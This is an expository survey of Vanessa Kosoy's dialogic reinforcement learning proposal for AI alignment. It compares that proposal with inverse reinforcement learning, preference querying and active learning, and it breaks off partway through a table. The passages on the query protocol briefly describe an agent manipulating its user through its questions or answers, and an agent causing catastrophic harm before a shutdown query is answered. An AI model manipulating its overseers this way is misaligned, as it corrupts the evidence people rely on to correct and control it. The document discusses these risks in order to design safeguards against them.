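# Learning by asking: how dialogic reinforcement learning relates to inverse reinforcement learning, preference querying and active learning

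## The setting: an agent that asks its user what they believe

Dialogic reinforcement learning is a proposed design for an AI that asks its user questions to learn what they know and value, then acts in ways that are good according to the user's own beliefs. Vanessa Kosoy proposed it in late 2019 as an approach to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

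Programmers cannot simply write those wants down. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described human values as a very narrow target, produced by complicated accidents of evolution on one particular planet. She added that more complex concepts take more data to learn. So an aligned system has to learn from people, and how much it can learn in a reasonable time is a mathematical question.

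Three older lines of research bear on that question. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. In preference querying, the learner asks people which of several options they prefer. Active learning studies which questions a learner should ask and how many it needs. Kosoy's proposal overlaps with all three, but differs from each in ways that affect whether their theorems apply to it.

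### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the theory of an agent that acts in an environment over time and collects rewards. The agent might be a robot that looks after its user's garden. At any moment the environment is in some *state* (dry soil, roses in bud). The robot picks an *action* (water, prune, wait), and the state changes, partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that determines the next action from everything the agent has observed so far. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the user values it.

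Rewards arrive one after another, and the usual way to total them is a discounted sum:

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the successive rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. When γ is near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1 if every reward is in that range.

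The robot starts with a set of *hypotheses* about how its environment works and a *prior*, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. Suppose the chance of rain on any day is 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under another, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. After one rainy day, Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a revised probability, or *posterior*, of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), about 0.82.

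*Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment. If V(π; e) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment e, then the regret of π in e is the value of the best policy for e minus V(π; e). A regret bound is a theorem guaranteeing that regret stays small, typically that it shrinks towards zero as the agent discounts future reward less or acts for longer. *Bayesian regret* is regret averaged over the prior.

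Kosoy emphasises regret bounds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. An agent that only maximises expected reward under its prior does well on average across possible universes, but it may do badly in the actual one. A regret bound applies to each hypothesis separately, so we can use it to determine which facts an agent can learn, and how fast.

The guarantee does not cover *traps*, which are bad states the agent can never leave. If one of two unfamiliar actions leads to a trap, and only trying them would reveal which, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. Kosoy's earlier work addresses this problem through delegation, in which the algorithm occasionally lets an external advisor choose the action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy, announced that work in *New paper* (2019).

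### The goal: low subjective regret

Ordinary regret compares a policy with the best one for the true environment. Kosoy puts the user's picture of the world in the place of the true environment. Let h∗ stand for the user's beliefs, and V(π; h∗) for the total reward the user would expect if the agent followed π. The *subjective regret* of π is

max V(π′; h∗) − V(π; h∗),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. The proposal asks for an agent whose subjective regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

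The beliefs h∗ must cover the user's values, about which the user may be unsure. They must also cover things the agent could do but never will, because V must assign a value to every policy. Kosoy makes sense of this by treating the agent's policy as the user's own action, as if the user were choosing which program to run. The user's beliefs then map each policy to a probability distribution over courses of events.

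Under Criterion A in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an AI is aligned to the extent that it maximises the user's expected utility under the user's own beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken. The argument for this criterion is that a rational person choosing an AI has no other standard to choose by. Kosoy argues that this does not make the user's errors permanent, because an agent that starts from the user's beliefs and then sees more evidence will reach better conclusions than the user has.

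The garden example shows the limits of that reply. Suppose a plant is harmful to the dog, but the user is 95 per cent sure that it is harmless and trusts a cheap laboratory test. The best policy under the user's own beliefs is to test before planting, so the agent tests the plant and discovers the mistake. If the user is instead *certain* that the plant is harmless, no test result can change that belief, and planting it at once carries no subjective regret. Low subjective regret therefore protects users only from errors they regard as possible.

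An agent restricted to the user's knowledge might also be limited by how much the user can compute. Kosoy addresses this by letting the user's beliefs refer to computations the user could never carry out. For example, a user may believe that a weather simulation is accurate without being able to run it, and the agent can run it and act on the output. This requires a theory of agents that learn about the results of programs as well as about the outside world. Kosoy first called this framework Turing reinforcement learning and now speaks of metacognitive agents.

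Kosoy herself raised a harder problem, which is that the bound assumes *realizability*, meaning that the user's actual beliefs are among the agent's hypotheses. If those beliefs are too intricate for the agent to model, the bound guarantees nothing. An agent could then be capable of catastrophic damage but unable to understand that its user would object. For this case, she proposed an additional requirement that running the agent should not leave the user worse off, by the user's own reckoning, than a cautious default would have. It is an open question whether an algorithm can meet both requirements at once, though she gave reasons to think it possible.

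### How the dialogue runs

The agent asks its questions in a formal language, which Kosoy labels F. Sentences of F describe a mathematical model of the world as the agent encounters it. That model has to represent how the environment behaves, what the user values, and *corruption*, meaning any process that manipulates the user or otherwise makes the user's answers unreliable as evidence.

Kosoy leaves the form of the values open. In the simplest version, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. This is the textbook assumption, but it is a poor fit for most things people care about. Kosoy's earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), proves a regret bound for an agent that never perceives the reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by some possibly costly experiment. The dialogic proposal also allows for values that change over time,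 and for values so uncertain that the user cannot put probabilities on them.

The model is also self-referential because it includes the question channel and the user's behaviour when answering. The agent can therefore ask the user how likely they think some other question is to mislead them.

A single exchange goes like this:

1. The agent selects a formal query. Typically this is a *belief query*, which asks for the probability of some sentence of F or the expected value of some quantity. "How likely are the roses to survive if nobody waters them before Friday?" is a simple instance; the useful ones will be far more complex.
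2. The agent attaches an *annotation*, a plain-language explanation meant both to convey the query and to convince the user that the wording matches the formal version.
3. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation.
4. If the annotation is right and the user is able to answer, the user answers.

Where the user's knowledge is regular enough, the agent can predict an answer from earlier ones instead of asking. Kosoy also wants to assume little about the user's competence, so the design has to tolerate refusals, changes of mind and contradictions. Part of her solution is a commitment mechanism, in which the agent asks for a firm answer only when it is about to take an irreversible step that depends on it. Because the agent could manipulate the user through its questions, it chooses them by *quantilization*, which means drawing at random from the better candidates instead of picking the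 best one.

Meanwhile, the agent is acting in the world, where it can do harm through ignorance. At first it follows a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing or imitating a human. It departs from the baseline only as it learns, from the user's answers and its own observations, which departures are safe. An effective agent therefore has to balance asking the user with finding out for itself. For example, it can ask whether the hose pressure will damage the seedlings, or it can try the hose on a patch of weeds.

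The user can also ask the agent questions in ordinary language. The agent translates each question into F and gives a justification of the translation and an attempted refutation. The user either accepts the translation or asks for another. Once the user accepts one, the agent answers as well as it can. Some answers would require a formal proof, which the agent may fail to find. Asking questions lets the user see the agent's plans and should make the user better at answering the agent's queries.

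A user who asks about a possible future might receive a detailed description that includes material that would manipulate anyone who read it. Kosoy suggests either limiting the channel to small amounts of data or building the agent's prior so that it recognises this danger. With such a prior, the agent could withhold part of an answer and tell the user that it has done so.

In a later variant, Kosoy added a query, "W?". The agent's prior assigns a small probability to a universe, labelled W, in which all its other assumptions are wrong and immediate shutdown is by far the best course. The query needs no annotation because Kosoy assumes the user understands it. The agent shuts down whenever it judges it likely enough that the user would answer yes at some uncorrupted future moment. She does not present this as a guarantee of safety. If the user comes to answer yes only after a catastrophe,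 the answer comes too late to prevent it.

### The objection that there are too many parts

A reader of the proposal complained that the design has many parts, and suggested proving that it is the universal answer to some formal question. The complaint is reasonable, because a design assembled from separate remedies gives readers reason to suspect that the next problem will require another one.

Kosoy replied that most of the parts correspond to assumptions about what kind of agent the user is. The dialogue reflects the assumption that the user is a linguistic agent, and she thought it plausible that only such agents have values definite enough to extend beyond the life they would have led on their own. Quantilization and the censoring of dangerous answers guard against the small fraction of possible inputs that can manipulate a person. The commitment mechanism and the handling of contradictions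 follow from people's limited access to their own knowledge, including knowledge of their values. Translation between formal and ordinary language is necessary because nobody knows in advance the protocol people use to communicate. The baseline policy instead reflects an assumption about the world, that the environment is not entirely secure.

She was less confident that these assumptions would reduce to something simpler. She argued that alignment touches many aspects of the world, so a reduction might need a theory that explains human civilisation and how it evolved at some abstract level.

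This addresses the charge of arbitrariness, since each part now has a stated reason that a critic can dispute. It doesn't provide the requested proof, because listing a remedy for each assumption doesn't show that the remedies work, either separately or together. Quantilization, for example, deliberately limits the agent's ability to choose the most informative question, while low regret depends on choosing informative questions.

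### What became of the proposal

When Kosoy first described dialogic reinforcement learning, she called the description preliminary but considered the scheme the most promising approach to alignment she knew of. She has since moved to another approach, Physicalist Superimitation, which she sets out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The name "dialogic reinforcement learning" does not appear there. Under the newer protocol, the AI considers each hypothesis about the universe, picks out the agents in it, identifies one of them as the user by its close causal contact with the AI, infers that agent's utility function, and chooses a policy to serve it. The AI gets its information from a model of the user as a computation, without asking the user questions. A follow-up note beneath the agenda, apparently from late 2024, reviews newer results and work in progress but does not return to the dialogic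 scheme.

The goal has lasted better than the method, since Criterion A restates subjective regret. Kosoy calls Physicalist Superimitation informal and fairly speculative, so it has not displaced the dialogic scheme because of any theorem. Her wider programme was still taking on people in January 2026, when a call linked from *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, her running page of notes, invited applicants to work under her mentorship. The mathematical problem she extracted from the dialogic proposal is of interest whether or not anyone ever builds the full design.

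### The reduced game

To start a theoretical investigation, Kosoy stripped the setting down to a game that ends with one action. It has these ingredients:

- A set A of *actions*, a set Q of *queries* and a set N of *annotations*.
- A set W of *worlds*, W = [0,1]^A × {good, bad, ugly}^(Q×N). Each world w assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to every action, and one of the labels "good", "bad" or "ugly" to every annotated query (q, n).
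- A fixed function σ that gives each query its meaning. For a query q, σ(q) is itself a function, which attaches a real number to each world.
- A set H of *hypotheses*, each of which is a probability distribution over W.
- The user's beliefs h∗, which are one of the hypotheses in H. The agent does not know which one.
- The agent's prior ζ, a probability distribution over H.

In each round the agent either takes an action or makes an annotated query. An action yields its reward and ends the game. A good query returns the expected value of σ(q) under h∗. A bad query returns nothing, and the agent may continue. An ugly query ends the game with zero reward.

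In the garden example, suppose the agent can water, for a reward of 0.6 whatever the weather, or wait, for a reward of 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The user thinks the probability of rain is 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, and ζ gives each hypothesis probability 0.5. Without asking, the agent expects a reward of 0.55 from waiting, so it waters and expects 0.6. If it knew h∗, it would wait in the first case and water in the second, for an average of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. One good query, "what reward do you expect from waiting?", is enough to raise the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.75. Now suppose the query is ugly with probability p, regardless of the weather and of which hypothesis holds, and is otherwise good. The expected reward from asking is then 0.75(1 − p), so the agent should ask only if p is below 0.2.

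Worlds include labels, so σ(q) can refer to the labels of other queries. The agent can therefore ask the user how likely another question is to be ugly. This preserves a little of the full proposal's self-reference in the game.

Kosoy's open problem is to find algorithms that come close to the best reward while asking little. In symbols, write r(a) for the reward of action a and E(X; h) for the expected value of X under beliefs h. On the most direct reading, the shortfall

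max E(r(a); h∗) − E(reward the agent earns; h∗),

with the maximum over actions a, should be small on average when h∗ is drawn from ζ, and so should the number of queries. She asks for sets of assumptions under which someone can prove a non-trivial bound, and equally for impossibility results. Some assumptions are clearly necessary. If every query is ugly, no algorithm can learn anything; if the agent can ask for the expected reward of each action and all those queries are good, as many queries as there are actions will always suffice. Her advice is to begin with bounds that depend on the sizes of the sets, then look for subtler measures of difficulty. Her model is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a number that captures how rich a class of yes-or-no rules is and hence how many examples a learner needs.

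Several details must be specified before this is a single well-posed problem. Kosoy does not say how to trade off reward against the number of queries, so a solution may cap the number of queries, subtract a penalty from the reward for each one, or minimise their number once the reward is good enough. She also does not limit the precision of the answers. If H is finite and some good query has a different expected value under every hypothesis, one exact answer identifies h∗, however large H is. An approximate answer, such as "about 70 per cent", provides much less information.

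The benchmark, "the best possible reward", is also ambiguous. Suppose the agent knows h∗, which gives equal probability to two worlds. In one, watering gives a reward of 1, waiting gives 0, and a certain query is good. In the other, the rewards are reversed and the query is bad. The best single action has an expected reward of 1/2, while an agent that asks the query first learns from the label alone which world it is in and can then get 1. The benchmark could be either figure, unless we assume that labels carry no information about rewards.

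The game's strongest idealisation is that an annotation affects it only through the label. A clumsy explanation can make a query bad and a manipulative one can make it ugly, but no explanation can produce a wrong answer, because every good query returns exactly what the user believes. The game therefore cannot represent a user who misreads the question and replies in good faith. It also leaves out the baseline policy, the user's own questions and everything that unfolds over time.

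### Four ways of learning from a person

The older fields learn from different kinds of information. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a human act. Kosoy observes that research there usually aims at behaviour as good as the human's, or better only because it is less noisy. Preference querying lets the learner influence what it sees, but an answer reveals only which option the person prefers. In classic active learning, the learner picks examples for a person to label and tries to infer the rule behind the labels, rather than the person's values.

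| Setting | What the human supplies | Who chooses the question | What is unknown | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Behaviour | Usually nobody; the learner observes | The reward function | Acting about as well as the human |
| Preference querying | Choices between options | Usually the agent | The reward function | Picking options the human values highly |
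| Active learning | Labels for examples | The learner | The rule that assigns the labels | Accurate prediction from few labels |
| Dialogic learning | Probabilities and expected values, plus verdicts on annotations | The agent | The user's beliefs, including beliefs about their own values | Low subjective regret with few queries |

The rows describe typical cases, and the full dialogic design can use more sources of evidence than its row lists. Its formal model includes the user's behaviour, so a dialogic agent may learn from what the user does as well as what the user says. The reduced game leaves out evidence from behaviour.

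## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, and choosing what behaviour to observe

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone follow a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

The learner starts with a complete description of the environment: the states, the actions, the discount factor γ, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It then observes the user's policy, either in full or as a finite record of actions, but never observes a reward. The only assumption connecting the behaviour to the reward is that the user acts optimally.

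### The optimality condition

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write R for the list of rewards, one per state. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the user's policy π, and let P_a be the same table for someone who always takes action a. If I is the identity matrix, then (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward that π earns from each starting state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central theorem: π is optimal if and only if

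(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality must hold in every row. In other words, the user could never gain by taking some other action for one step and then going back to π.

In a simple example, a flower bed is either dry or moist. Watering makes it moist the next day, and leaving it alone makes it dry. The user waters every day. The inequality then implies only that R(moist) ≥ R(dry), so the user may care a great deal about moist soil or hardly at all.

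A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, in this and every other environment, because it makes the left-hand side zero. A user with this reward is indifferent between policies, so every policy is optimal for them, including the one the learner observed.

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called *degeneracy*. They proposed picking the one that favours the observed policy over its alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, that rule assigns 1 to moist soil and 0 to dry soil, the strongest preference the scale allows. This guess does no harm while watering is free, but if water costs money, a robot that relies on it may run up a large bill for a user who hardly cares whether the soil is moist.

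### Allowing for mistakes

Real users slip up, and one slip can contradict the optimality condition. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strict condition with a probability. The chance that the user takes action a in state s is proportional to

exp(αQ*(s, a; R)),

where Q*(s, a; R) is the total reward the user can expect by taking action a now and acting optimally from then on. The number α expresses confidence in the user's competence. At α = 0 the user acts at random, and as α grows the user's choices approach the optimal ones.

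Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Under the first, watering beats waiting by 1 unit of Q*, and under the second, the user is indifferent. With α = 2, the chance of watering on any day is 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.64 after one day of watering and 0.85 after three. Multiplying the daily probabilities assumes that the user follows one fixed policy throughout, so the method does not suit users who are still learning.

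Ng and Russell's rule is a special case that, given a fully known, optimal policy, returns the single most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir thought a single answer was usually a poor summary, because several quite different reward functions may each be probable. In simulated environments of 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's did. It needs a lot of computation, because the learner has to sample many reward functions and keep track of the optimal policy for each. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler that scales better.

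One of their theorems shows that a learner that must act without further evidence should follow the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the environment, so averaging that value over the posterior gives the same result as computing it once with the average reward. The learner therefore needs only the expected reward for each state, which is the kind of quantity a belief query returns.

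The shortcut relies on a known environment. In Kosoy's setting, a hypothesis covers both the user's beliefs about the world and their values, and the two may be correlated. Suppose that under one hypothesis the user thinks fertiliser always produces blooms and values blooms at 1, while under the other the user thinks it never works and values blooms at 0. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the expected value of fertilising is 0.5. Multiplying the average belief by the average value gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is wrong. The agent has to ask about the product of belief and value, or find out which beliefs and values occur together.

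### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

More data reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward function, but some uncertainty remains however much data it has. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much remains. They assumed that the learner knows the user's whole policy, as it would after unlimited observation, and asked which changes to the reward function would leave that policy unchanged.

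Rescaling is the simplest such change. An optimal user behaves the same way if every reward doubles. A noisy user of the Ramachandran and Amir type chooses more consistently when rewards are larger, so behaviour reveals the scale if the learner knows α. If the learner doesn't know α, it can't determine the scale, because doubling R while halving α produces identical behaviour.

*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole course of events, these additions cancel except for a term −Φ(s₀) that depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. For example, Φ could be 5 when the hedge is trimmed and 0 when it is not. Shaping then adds 5γ for trimming the hedge, subtracts 5(1 − γ) for each day it stays trimmed, and subtracts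 5 when it grows out again. A learner could conclude that the user enjoys the act of trimming and slightly dislikes a trimmed hedge, when the user has no feelings about the hedge.

A third kind of change moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose the seeds germinate half the time, and the user values germination at 1 and failure at 0. Sowing is then worth 0.5 on average. It would also be worth 0.5 if the user valued germination at −9 and failure at 10, so no behaviour in this garden can distinguish the two reward functions.

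Skalse and colleagues proved that, for noisy users with a known α, potential shaping and this redistribution are the only ambiguities left. Neither matters if the agent will act in the same environment, because any reward function that fits the data leads to a policy that is optimal for the true one. They can matter if the environment changes. For example, if better compost raises the germination rate to 90 per cent, sowing is worth 0.9 under the true reward and −7.1 under the other. More generally, if an action's effects differ from those in the training environment, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function that fits all the data gives the action that expected reward. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the resulting state as well as on the action.

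The ambiguity is less serious in Amin and Singh's setting, where rewards depend only on the state. Two reward functions that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so the difference has no practical importance. How much ambiguity matters also depends on the system's purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a wrong reward function is acceptable in a system built to imitate someone, if the imitation is good, but not in one built to find out what a person wants. They add that no simple model of human choice is quite right, which is a separate source of error.

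### Estimating the whole set of explanations

Instead of picking one reward function by some rule, the learner can aim for the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this target for tasks that last a fixed number of steps, H. A reward function belongs to the set exactly when it has the form

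r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a),

where V may be any function of the state and the step, with value zero after the last step. The penalty A(s, a) is zero for actions the user takes, and may be any non-negative number for actions the user never takes. (They also keep every reward between −1 and 1.) The V terms are potential shaping again. The penalty is new, and it arises because the user is exactly optimal. A user who never digs up the lawn may consider it a little worse than mowing or a disaster, and the record is the same.

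With S states and A actions, they proved that estimating the set to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, can require on the order of

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

samples. In their setting the learner may test the environment, and look up the user's action, in any state it likes. Even so, sampling everywhere equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this bound, so in the worst case clever selection gains little.

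Much of this cost comes from not knowing the environment. If the learner already knows how the environment works and the user always takes the same action in a given situation, the learner can recover the user's whole policy from one observation per state and step, or at most SH observations. If the learner has only a fixed record of behaviour, however, that record may omit many states. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports that theorists now approach this case by bounding the feasible set between a smaller set and a larger one, both of which can be learned.

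More varied observations can reduce the remaining ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that, for a certain kind of noisy user, the learner can recover the reward function up to a constant by observing the same user in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. This is a good reason to have the learner arrange such variation.

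### Choosing what to observe

The smallest change from watching a user to asking them questions is to pick a state and ask what they would do there, as Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano did in 2009. For example, a robot that has only seen the user garden in good weather might ask about a late frost, if under one hypothesis the user would cover the roses and under another they would save the vegetables. This saves the user time because they don't have to demonstrate what they do in routine states. But the answers still only describe one policy in one environment, so all the ambiguities from the last two sections remain.

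Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environment. Their most powerful version allows any transition probabilities at all on a fixed set of d states, and the algorithm has two stages:

1. To find the best state, the learner pairs up the candidates and builds a world in which the user, starting from either member of a pair, can stay or switch to the other. Each such experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.
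2. For every other state s, the learner offers a gamble. The user can remain in s, or move permanently to the worst state with probability p and to the best state with probability 1 − p. By adjusting p up or down after each experiment, the learner closes in on the value at which the user is indifferent.

If the user is indifferent between a plain lawn and a gamble with a 0.3 chance of permanent flood and a 0.7 chance of permanent full bloom, the lawn is worth 0.7 on a scale where flood is 0 and bloom is 1. The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). For d = 100 states and an accuracy of ε = 0.01, about 7 experiments find the best state, 7 find the worst and 7 place the others, 21 in all. So few are needed partly because each experiment reveals the user's choice in all 100 states at once.

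Even this treatment cannot rule out the zero reward, because a user who is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including exactly like a user with definite tastes. Amin and Singh therefore do not require the learner to recognise indifference.

They also concede that nobody can rearrange a user's world at will. When only some environments are available, they propose a greedy rule in which the learner always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate reward functions. If the best possible strategy eliminates a certain volume with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume using at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V bounds the total volume. To show the benefit of observing behaviour in several environments, they simulated a 10 × 10 maze with one state of reward 10, five of reward 1 and the rest at 0. Even the best of 1,300 methods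 that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 in at least one state's reward.

### Asking for whole demonstrations

In driving and many other skills, people find it easier to act for a while than to label isolated moments. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the learner choose a starting state and receive a full demonstration from there. The learner chooses the state with the highest *expected information gain*, which is its uncertainty about the demonstration minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the reward function. The subtraction removes uncertainty that comes from chance or from noise in the user's behaviour.

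They tested the method on simulated experts in two small grid worlds. The first was a 6 × 6 grid with a goal worth 100, ordinary path squares worth −1, and squares of water, mud and lava with unknown penalties between 0 and 100. One corner was a "jail" with no exit. The second was a 7 × 7 grid with a random reward in each square. In both, choosing starting states by expected information gain left the learner less uncertain about the rewards, and with a better policy, than choosing them at random or by two simpler rules.

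One of those simpler rules, from earlier work, starts each demonstration where the expert's action is hardest for the learner to predict. It failed completely on the first grid. All actions are equally good in jail, so the expert picks among them at random and the choice is never predictable. The rule kept selecting demonstrations that started in jail, which contained no information about water, mud or lava.

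A whole demonstration taught the learner more than one labelled state did. But the demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and labelling the same number of individually chosen states taught it more than a demonstration did. Which is better depends on how much of the user's time each takes, which the experiments could not measure because no humans took part.

### Learning from surprises

So far the learner has studied first and acted later. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) combines the two. Its agent performs a series of tasks for one human. Each task has its own known reward R, for example for parking the car. The human also has a fixed private reward θ that applies in every task, for example for courtesy to pedestrians. The human wants the agent to maximise θ + R.

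In each task the agent proposes a policy. If the policy's value is within a tolerance ε of the best possible, the human accepts it and gives no further feedback. Otherwise, the proposal counts as a *surprise*, and the human demonstrates an optimal policy. The aim is to keep the total number of surprises small.

When the agent may choose the tasks, it can identify θ quickly just by asking for demonstrations. In each task, the human can either stay in a state s for good or leave for a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. The human stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. By adjusting R(s) from task to task, the agent halves the range of possible values for θ(s) each time, and it does this for all states in parallel. If every θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate each of them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. This also removes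 the ambiguity in the scale of θ, because the human compares θ(s) with a reward in known units.

The harder case is a series of tasks that the agent does not control, and that an adversary may even choose. Identifying θ is then hopeless in general, because the adversary can repeat one task forever. But a repeated task causes no further surprises once the human has demonstrated it. Amin and colleagues proved that the number of surprises is at most

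2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of components of θ. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this is 1,064.

The proof is geometric. The value of a policy is (θ + R)·x, where x lists the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state. The agent keeps an ellipsoid containing every θ it still considers possible, and acts as if θ were the ellipsoid's centre, c. When its choice x surprises the human, the human demonstrates x∗.

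- By the definition of a surprise, (θ + R)·(x∗ − x) > ε.
- The agent preferred x at the centre, so (c + R)·(x∗ − x) ≤ 0.
- Subtracting gives (θ − c)·(x∗ − x) > ε, so the true θ lies on one side of a known plane through c.

The agent discards every candidate on the other side and fits the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. By a standard result on ellipsoids, this shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The volume has a lower limit, because no candidate within ε/2 of the true θ in every component is ever discarded. Dividing the total possible shrinkage by the shrinkage per surprise, both on a log scale, bounds the number of surprises.

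Against the worst adversary, any algorithm will face at least on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises, so the bound is too high by at most a factor of roughly d. The adversary can cause this many surprises by asking about one component at a time, whereas an agent that picks its own tasks learns about all of them at once.

The theorem bounds the number of demonstrations, but not the work of checking every proposal, which the human must do until the agent has identified θ. It also limits only how often the agent is wrong, not how badly. That may be acceptable if the human reviews proposals before the agent carries them out. Where an unreviewed action could be irreversible, the agent needs another safeguard, such as letting the human act, as in Kosoy's Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning.

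### A human who wants to be understood

In all these models, the human either acts as usual or responds to a request. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a human and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the human knows. Because the human benefits when the agent understands the reward function, teaching can be worthwhile. A gardener might walk past the weeds and start with the neglected roses, only to show the robot which plants matter.

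If the human is teaching, an inefficient action may be a signal, and an agent that reads it as an ordinary attempt to maximise reward will draw the wrong conclusion. As Amin and colleagues point out, the cooperative game takes place in a single environment, so the reward function remains ambiguous. Cooperation lets the human reveal more through actions, but only what actions in that environment can express. The dialogic proposal also assumes a user who wants the agent to succeed, but it lets that user help through language.

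### What carries over to belief queries

The methods for choosing informative situations apply to belief queries almost unchanged. Calculating expected information gain requires only a probability for each possible answer under each hypothesis. The calculation is simpler in the reduced game, where a good query returns exactly what the user believes. Once the hypothesis is fixed, the answer contains no noise, so the expected information gain equals the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The agent can therefore expect to learn most by asking where the answer is hardest to predict, a strategy that failed badly in the jail example. Amin and Singh's greedy rule should carry over too, because the argument for it relies on each answer ruling out hypotheses and never bringing one back. Both conclusions assume that the agent knows the query will be good, so they don't cover a very informative query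 that might be ugly.

The ambiguity theorems are much less limiting when the agent can ask questions, because they apply to what can be inferred from a policy, and a belief query can request information that no policy contains. For example, a user can report in one answer that they value every outcome equally, which no amount of behaviour could establish. To separate the two explanations of the sowing, the agent can ask how much the user values a seed that germinates. It can also ask about a world in which germination is more likely, without having to build one. In the same way, it could replace Amin and Singh's 21 designed environments with 21 sets of hypothetical questions.

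Suppose the agent asks only for the expected total reward of complete policies, all starting from the same state. Shaping with Φ = 0 at that state doesn't change the answers, and neither does moving reward between an action's outcomes while keeping its expected reward the same. That doesn't matter in the reduced game, where the agent takes one action and needs only its expected reward. But an agent that will later work under changed conditions must also ask about the individual rewards that make up those totals. The agent must also supply a scale, because the reduced game assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a real user has no such scale in mind. It could perhaps do this by naming a best and a worst outcome or by comparing everything with money.

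Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation gives up this advantage and infers values without asking questions. It draws on the user's entire policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and looks for a simple utility function under which any policy that does as well as the user's must be complicated. This rules out the contrived explanation that the user merely values doing whatever they do. The utility function may still be ambiguous. Kosoy conjectured that, in an idealised case, a policy determines its utility function almost uniquely. A reader proposed a counterexample that changes the utility of outcomes the policy never leads to, and Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated, though a modified version might hold.

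One reason researchers keep returning to behaviour is that, as Metelli and colleagues remark, people are uncomfortable when asked to describe their intentions and much happier to demonstrate what they think is right. A belief query avoids the ambiguity of behaviour only if the user can answer it, and the gardener who waters every morning may not know what probability of flood they would accept in exchange for a garden in full bloom.

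## Separating what a user believes from what a user wants

The methods in the last section mostly assume that the user knows how the environment works. Real users have partial and mistaken beliefs, so each choice depends on both what they expect to happen and what they want to happen, and the learner knows neither.

### Two users who choose alike

Suppose a robot manages its user's field. Crop A gives a harvest only if it rains, and crop B only if the season is dry. A failed crop is worth nothing. The robot has two hypotheses about its user:

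| | Probability of rain | Value of harvesting A | Value of harvesting B | Expected value of planting A | Expected value of planting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| User 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

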